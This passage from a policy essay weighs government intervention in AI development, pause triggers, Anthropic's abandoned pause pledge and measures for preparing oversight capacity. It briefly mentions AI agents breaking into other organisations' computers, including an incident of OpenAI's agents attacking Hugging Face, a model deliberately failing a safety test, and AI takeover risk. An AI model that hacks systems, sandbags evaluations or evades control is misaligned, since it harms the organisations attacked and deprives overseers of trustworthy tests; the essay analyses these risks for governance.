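If the government is most likely to fail where the danger is greatest, the benefit of intervention nearly disappears. This could happen if mistrust and haste make both the AI race and its regulation worse. But danger could also frighten governments into taking regulation seriously, in which case intervention would be better than the simple formula suggests. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

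A bad intervention also does less harm if it can be reversed. Officials withdrew the order against Fable 5 within three weeks, so even a mistaken order needn't do lasting damage. If governments could cancel half of all bad interventions early enough to return to the default course, the pessimist's average risk from bad intervention would fall from 70 to 60 per cent, and the limit on bungling would rise from 64 to 78 per cent. Some parts of Plan A are easier to undo than others, since a government can switch off a data centre but can't retract a published algorithm. In the scenario, by 2040 people have handed so much over to AIs that they couldn't shut them all down.

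The formula leaves out whether anyone has the right to make the decision. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would take a risk of about 15 per cent with everybody's lives, though most people have no vote in either country. Hamamoto reports that people outside the United States would get an average dividend of $1,200 in 2032, compared with $45,000 for Americans. Plan A describes this as a concession to political reality and doesn't claim that it is fair. One critic whom thezvi quotes can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, which America wants in Canada because they would be easy to attack there. The default course has no better claim to consent, since a few companies are taking the risk without asking anyone. Fairness also affects whether a plan works, because people are more likely to evade or overturn rules they consider illegitimate.

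The numbers are much less precise than they look. *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, Globaia's collection of such estimates, warns that figures for the probability of doom are informal and not strictly comparable, because they use different definitions of doom, time periods and conditions. The estimates for Plan A have the same problem, since they may describe different outcomes and different versions of the plan. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under an earlier Plan A, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In Lifland's supplement, the authors' estimates for the 2026 version range from 19 to 30 per cent, while Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the risk of total catastrophe was about 15 per cent. Lifland is "very much not confident" in his exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D.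 Lawfare reports that within about a month of publishing the plan, Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

If each of the pessimist's three numbers could be wrong by just 10 points in either direction, the highest chance of government bungling at which intervention is still worthwhile could be anywhere from 27 to 100 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of bungling at 20 per cent can support intervention throughout that range, but at 60 per cent they can't rely on the formula to decide.

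## Preparing triggers and options before a crisis

People who can't yet tell whether intervention would help can still prepare for it. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but it wrote more than a dozen supplements on how to carry it out. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave Friedman's reason for preparing this way, which is that whoever has a plan ready has an advantage in a crisis.

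What is politically possible can change quickly. In January 2020 hardly any Western politician would have proposed closing every school and telling healthy people to stay at home. By the end of March many governments had done both, mostly without a plan for ending the measures. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recall that epidemiologists early that year dismissed Covid because it was less common than flu, although current case numbers are a poor guide to the threat from a disease that is spreading exponentially. Winter and Bullock fear that institutions will misjudge AI in the same way.

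Foreign policy has a similar record. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms they might take. Chorev and Predd think AI could force leaders to scramble again this decade, and that some ideas that look infeasible today will seem obvious in hindsight.

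*Our current big stupid*, a post by someone who fears an AI takeover, considers what governments could do if 40 per cent of the public came to share that fear, perhaps because another 1 per cent of people lost their jobs every month. The post criticises researchers for having hardly any plans for that situation, and suggests they study the chip supply chain and its choke points as closely as they study AI. One commenter warned that public agreement might not last, as with Covid, which began with a broad wish to keep one another safe, but where caution soon became a sign of political allegiance.

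Another commenter doubted that public opinion would matter much, citing a study of American policy in which the views of economic elites had a weight of 0.76 and those of average citizens only 0.03. But the study's model explained 7 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes, so it is a poor guide to what 40 per cent of voters could achieve.

### What makes a trigger usable

A trigger is an observable event that people agree in advance will prompt a change of course. Without one, those who would lose out under a plan can always argue that the time hasn't come. A usable trigger is hard to dispute and comes early enough for people to act. It also needs a named response and somebody responsible for carrying it out. For example, a developer could commit to stopping a training run within a day if its AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, and to letting outside evaluators decide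 when the run can resume. A promise that "companies will act responsibly if models become dangerous" meets none of these conditions.

The events that are easiest to measure are often poor indicators of danger. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the limit would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update such definitions, although this gives officials more discretion and companies more to dispute.

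A trigger closer to the danger is harder to define. Anthropic, for example, has a trigger for AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. The two can differ greatly, because a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress.

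The table compares four possible triggers.

| Possible trigger | Who could observe it | What people might dispute | How much warning it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run costs more than a set amount | Auditors who can see the accounts | Which costs count | Less each year, as training gets cheaper |
| A model could help someone make biological weapons | Evaluators, perhaps after a long laboratory trial | Whether the results apply to real attackers | Some, if the trial ends before a stronger model appears |
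| AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Mainly the developer | How to measure progress | Little, since an intelligence explosion may have begun |
| An AI agent breaks into another organisation | The victim | Whether the model or its instructions were at fault | None for that attack, but perhaps some for worse ones |

One advantage of using incidents as triggers is that they can be hard to dispute. Nobody disputes, for example, that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But incident-based triggers take effect only after some damage has been done, and they may miss hidden faults, so governments would need other triggers as well.

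How early a trigger must come depends partly on how well people have prepared. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months. If evaluators test for it every six months, officials argue about the result for two months and the response takes another four months to organise, a year could pass between the ability reaching the trigger and the response starting. The ability could grow eightfold in that time, so the trigger would have to be set at an eighth of the dangerous level. With monthly tests and a response that officials could start within another month, the trigger could be set at about 70 per cent of that level. Preparation therefore allows a later trigger, which would cause fewer false alarms and be easier to defend.

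### The case for pausing on a condition

In March 2023 an open letter called for an immediate six-month pause on training the most powerful models. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten post about a debate later that year, says the debate's organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for that pause. Most people thought it would have changed little, because companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs.

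Many participants preferred a conditional pause, in which developers would stop improving a model when standard tests showed that it was close to being dangerous, and resume once they could show that the danger was under control. Because the pause would come later, safety researchers would have more capable models to study. There might also be clearer evidence of danger by then, which could persuade governments to extend the pause. More people would support it, since nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing, and even an optimist can agree not to build something that tests show to be very dangerous.

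An unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to cheat than a conditional one, because it doesn't depend on a test that a company could manipulate or a model could deliberately fail. It can also start before governments agree on what counts as danger. International negotiations take years, so a government that waits for a trigger before it starts negotiating will probably be too late.

A conditional pause can be long. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky imagined developers advancing only as far as they could with negligible risk of catastrophe, then pausing again until they understood the next step. He thought this cycle could plausibly last for decades.

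Vitalik Buterin has proposed that people who disagree about AI should agree on triggers now, because each side expects events to prove it right. For example, a worried person might think there is an 80 per cent chance that AI will pass some alarming test by 2030, while a sceptic puts the chance at 10 per cent. Both think campaigners have a 30 per cent chance of getting a strict law passed without any agreement. If the two make a binding agreement to support the law only if AI passes the test, both are better off by their own estimates, because the worried person thinks the law's chance rises to 80 per cent and the sceptic thinks it falls to 10.

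The bargain works because the two sides disagree about what will happen. It helps less when people disagree about who should have power, since someone who fears a government takeover may oppose the law even after AI passes the test. The worried person may also refuse the bargain if AI would pass the test too late to give a useful warning. Whoever loses will be tempted to say the test was flawed, so the agreement needs to be harder to change than a promise.

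### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known commitment to a conditional pause was in force from September 2023 to February 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model at each level would need. It committed the company to stop training or releasing more powerful models if those safeguards weren't ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

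The policy did lead to some action. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards, including software that blocks help with chemical and biological weapons, as a precaution for models that might have crossed the threshold. The company could afford these safeguards on its own, and it says the policy led it to develop them.

Measurement was harder. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one set of tests three days late. More seriously, its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin it had promised for a sixfold increase in scale. It said current techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushing them.

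By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that biological risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had similar trouble with the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. On 10 February it judged that its latest model hadn't crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was getting hard to establish and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

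Two weeks later it dropped the pledge. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds were so ambiguous that crossing one, or nearly crossing it, did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- The American political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company might find the safeguards for later levels impossible. RAND considers the strongest standard for protecting models against theft "currently not possible", and thinks it will probably need help from national security agencies.

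Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" in a press statement that Firstpost reported. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even stop.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps the existing safeguards but turns many of the stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. In April, it clarified that it can still pause if it wants to.

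When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, critics felt misled about how binding the old version had been. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. He also noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The old version had an escape clause in case competitors lacked similar safeguards, but it was in a footnote. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a promise isn't a commitment if its maker can change it at any time.

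A defender of the original policy replied that its usefulness had always depended on governments turning such promises into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. Karnofsky also said political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes. Another commenter objected that Anthropic's leaders could influence political support, and that if competition was forcing the company to abandon safeguards, they should say so loudly and tell the public that a pause is possible. Amodei has since done part of this by calling for a slower pace and federal limits.

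In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now consider all the companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first with the change to a weaker promise. They came to accept it because they thought Anthropic's only alternatives were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt the company to understate the extra risk from its models. They preferred an honest admission, though they still worry that Anthropic largely evaluates itself and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

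It's hard to see how the pledge could have held once keeping it would have seriously hurt the company's business. The thresholds were easy to dispute, and the company that stood to lose from stopping was the one deciding whether it had crossed them. Its rivals hadn't promised to stop with it. A law could fix the last two problems by giving the decision to an outside body and applying the same rule to every developer, but it couldn't make the thresholds any clearer. Anthropic's six-week delay this autumn shows that a company can also pause without a trigger. But the company chose the reason and the length, so the delay is weak evidence of whether it would stop when it didn't want to.

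### Preparing without committing

An outside body can make these decisions only if its staff understand the tests and it has a legal right to see the results. Winter and Bullock want governments to build this capacity now and avoid restrictive rules until they know more, a strategy they call radical optionality. They assume that within ten years AI could transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what form this would take. They also expect that some government oversight will be inevitable and will take years to prepare.

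The word "radical" refers to how much they would spend. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5 per cent would justify almost any realistic cost. For example, a $10 billion programme with a 5 per cent chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save about 400,000 lives on average, for about $25,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of American safety regulation. But if the programme also had a 6 per cent chance of raising the risk by the same amount, it would do more harm than good on average, whatever it cost. So the argument only works for measures that are very unlikely to backfire.

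**Reporting.** Winter and Bullock want companies to publish what they can and report more sensitive details privately to the federal government. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that they say would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and the government abandoned the rule. Winter and Bullock would later add auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety policies. Reports would be most useful if AI advanced quickly and companies could see the danger before the public did. If progress stalled, the companies would have wasted a little time. The main risks of misuse are that trade secrets leak or that officials punish a company they dislike by demanding excessive paperwork.

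**Whistleblower protection.** Employees may be the only people outside a company's leadership who know about a problem. California's new protections for reporting catastrophic risks cover only staff whose job is to deal with those risks. A bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who told the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. American railway workers already have similar protection. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a model like Mythos without warning would probably have been legal, although the release might have done great harm. The bill would help most if a company hid a fault or the government had few other sources of information. A dishonest employee could use the bill's protections to take trade secrets or bring a frivolous lawsuit.

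**Sharing information.** Companies may avoid warning one another about dangers because they fear breaking competition law, so Winter and Bullock want clear exemptions for safety information. They also want secure channels between agencies and between allies. These would be valuable in a sudden emergency, when there is no time to set them up. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already test some models together before release. But channels between allies depend on the allies staying friendly, and companies could abuse a broad exemption to fix prices or keep out competitors.

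**Flexible rules.** A conditional rule can stay dormant until its trigger occurs, so it imposes little burden if the danger never appears. But somebody has to be able to update the trigger. The European Union lets its AI Office decide much of what counts as a model with "systemic risk", but the law itself applies the rules to models, not companies, so it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one. Flexibility is most useful when AI develops in a way nobody expected. It also allows officials to extend their own powers without asking the legislature. Winter and Bullock would limit this by narrowing what the agency can decide and having elected politicians supervise it.

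**Testing and expertise.** Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, its American counterpart. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money and a wider role. They also suggest a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, since it can't match the salaries that AI companies pay. Experts would be useful in almost any future, whether the government wanted to license models, inspect Chinese data centres or tell a real danger from a false alarm. But they could also help it run a secret national project, and they may not stay independent. A reader who summarised Bullock (2026) for AI Frontiers pointed to a Supreme Court ruling in June that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader thought this would make it very hard to build an expert staff.

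**Security against theft.** A company that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can delay the release, but the delay achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen the model. Winter and Bullock want the government to write detailed security standards and make them a condition of federal grants and contracts. The standards would be most valuable in a hostile world, but they would also prevent theft by criminals in a peaceful one. But security can become an excuse for secrecy, and the Pentagon has shown how much pressure a government can put on a company through contracts.

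**Leaving room for the states.** In 2025 Congress considered banning states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock think Congress should eventually replace many state rules with federal ones, but only after it has decided what the federal rules should be. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so it could take a long time to repeal a mistaken ban. State laws are most useful when the federal government is deadlocked. But if fifty states wrote conflicting rules, companies would face high costs with little gain in safety.

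Devices for monitoring data centres under an international agreement fit the logic of Winter and Bullock's list, though they aren't on it. They take time to develop, so governments that waited for a crisis might have to negotiate without them. They would be most useful if the United States and China wanted a deal. Whoever controlled them might also use them to spy on the data centres' customers, unless the design kept private data hidden.

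Buterin has suggested preparing a stronger option, a button that would cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years (Windows Central, *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*). If that power doubles every year, a 90 per cent cut would undo a little over three years of growth, and a 99 per cent cut more than six. The button would gain time in an emergency, but building it would cost far more than hiring experts, and a false alarm would be extremely expensive.

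### Several futures, several plans

Relying on a single plan is risky because many plans depend on political events that nobody can predict. A treaty to slow AI would be almost impossible during a war over Taiwan. The war might also cut off most of America's supply of new chips, which would change how urgent the treaty was. A legal takeover of AI companies is much easier for a president whose party controls Congress. Controls on the chip supply need help from countries like the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and a quarrel between America and Europe could end that cooperation. If the government crippled the leading AI company, that company could no longer use its lead to work on safety.

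In November, voters gave the Democrats both houses of Congress under a Republican president, which settled one of these questions at least until 2029. Short timelines would settle others. If superintelligence arrives by 2028, Trump and Xi will probably still be in charge, and a plan that only works with more trusting leaders would be useless. Both men are also old enough that a long pause might deprive them of life-extending medicine, so a plan for one has to give them a reason to agree anyway.

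The uncertainty about the rest is the main argument for a portfolio, in which different people prepare different measures. The table gives invented figures for how many percentage points each measure would cut from the risk of catastrophe in four possible futures. A minus sign means the measure adds risk.

| Measure | US–China deal becomes possible (20% likely) | War over Taiwan (15%) | Deadlock in Washington (40%) | AI progress stalls (25%) | Average |
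|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification hardware | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Government expertise | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Whistleblower protection | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Broad emergency powers | 2 | 4 | −2 | −1 | about 0 |

Verification hardware has the highest average value, but nearly all of that value comes from the future in which there is a deal. If the chance of a deal were 5 per cent instead of 20, and the chance of deadlock were 15 points higher, its average would fall to about 1.1, while expertise and whistleblower protection would each average about 1.9. Anyone unsure of their forecast of relations with China therefore has good reason to prepare all three.

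People should spread their efforts across several measures when the returns on each diminish, as they usually do. The first ten experts in a government office, for example, probably matter more than the next ten. If every extra dollar achieved as much as the one before, it would be best for funders to give all the money to the measure with the highest expected benefit, even if they were unsure how well each measure would work. Differences in skill are another reason to spread efforts, since a chip engineer may be little help in drafting a whistleblower law.

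Some measures, by contrast, achieve nothing until they are finished. Suppose the first three measures in the table cost the same, and there is enough money to complete two of them. Finishing the hardware and hiring all the experts would reduce the risk by 4.6 points. If each measure got two-thirds of the money it needed, the unfinished hardware would be useless, and the other two might reduce the risk by only about 2.6 points together. So it may be better to leave some options out than to prepare all of them badly. Whistleblower protection is a special case because it needs votes in Congress much more than money.

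Hedging can also become an excuse for never choosing. A government could keep funding reports and experts and waiting for slightly better evidence while companies approached superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence within a few years may reasonably think that radical optionality delays restrictions until it is too late. Winter and Bullock reply that supporters of stricter rules should back its measures anyway, because a treaty or a ban on new data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They made that judgement in April, and voters have since approved dozens of local measures against data centres, so what is politically possible may be changing faster than they expected.

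A more basic objection is that any new power makes it more tempting to act. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators may start imagining problems that justify using their new powers, and can't promise that nobody will abuse the authority they propose. They think elected politicians can keep agencies in check, which is less reassuring when the president is the person most likely to abuse the power. But most of their measures give the government knowledge and staff, which are harder to turn against a company than a power to shut it down.

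They left emergency powers off their list for this reason. In a real emergency, a president might need to remove a dangerous model from military suppliers or force a company to change it within hours. The government took or threatened much the same steps against Anthropic in a contract dispute. Winter and Bullock think that banning officials from using AI systems that fail to refuse illegal orders in tests would offer partial protection. Barak's doubts about AI in classified facilities suggest that such a ban could miss the most serious cases.

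A good trigger could make an emergency power less dangerous. Congress could allow the president to suspend a model only after an independent body had confirmed a specified event, and make the order expire after 60 days unless Congress voted to extend it. In the Fable 5 affair, a written trigger would have given Anthropic a standard to meet and let a court check whether the condition for acting had been met. Such a trigger would also slow the government, perhaps by a day or two, which could be too long in the worst emergency.
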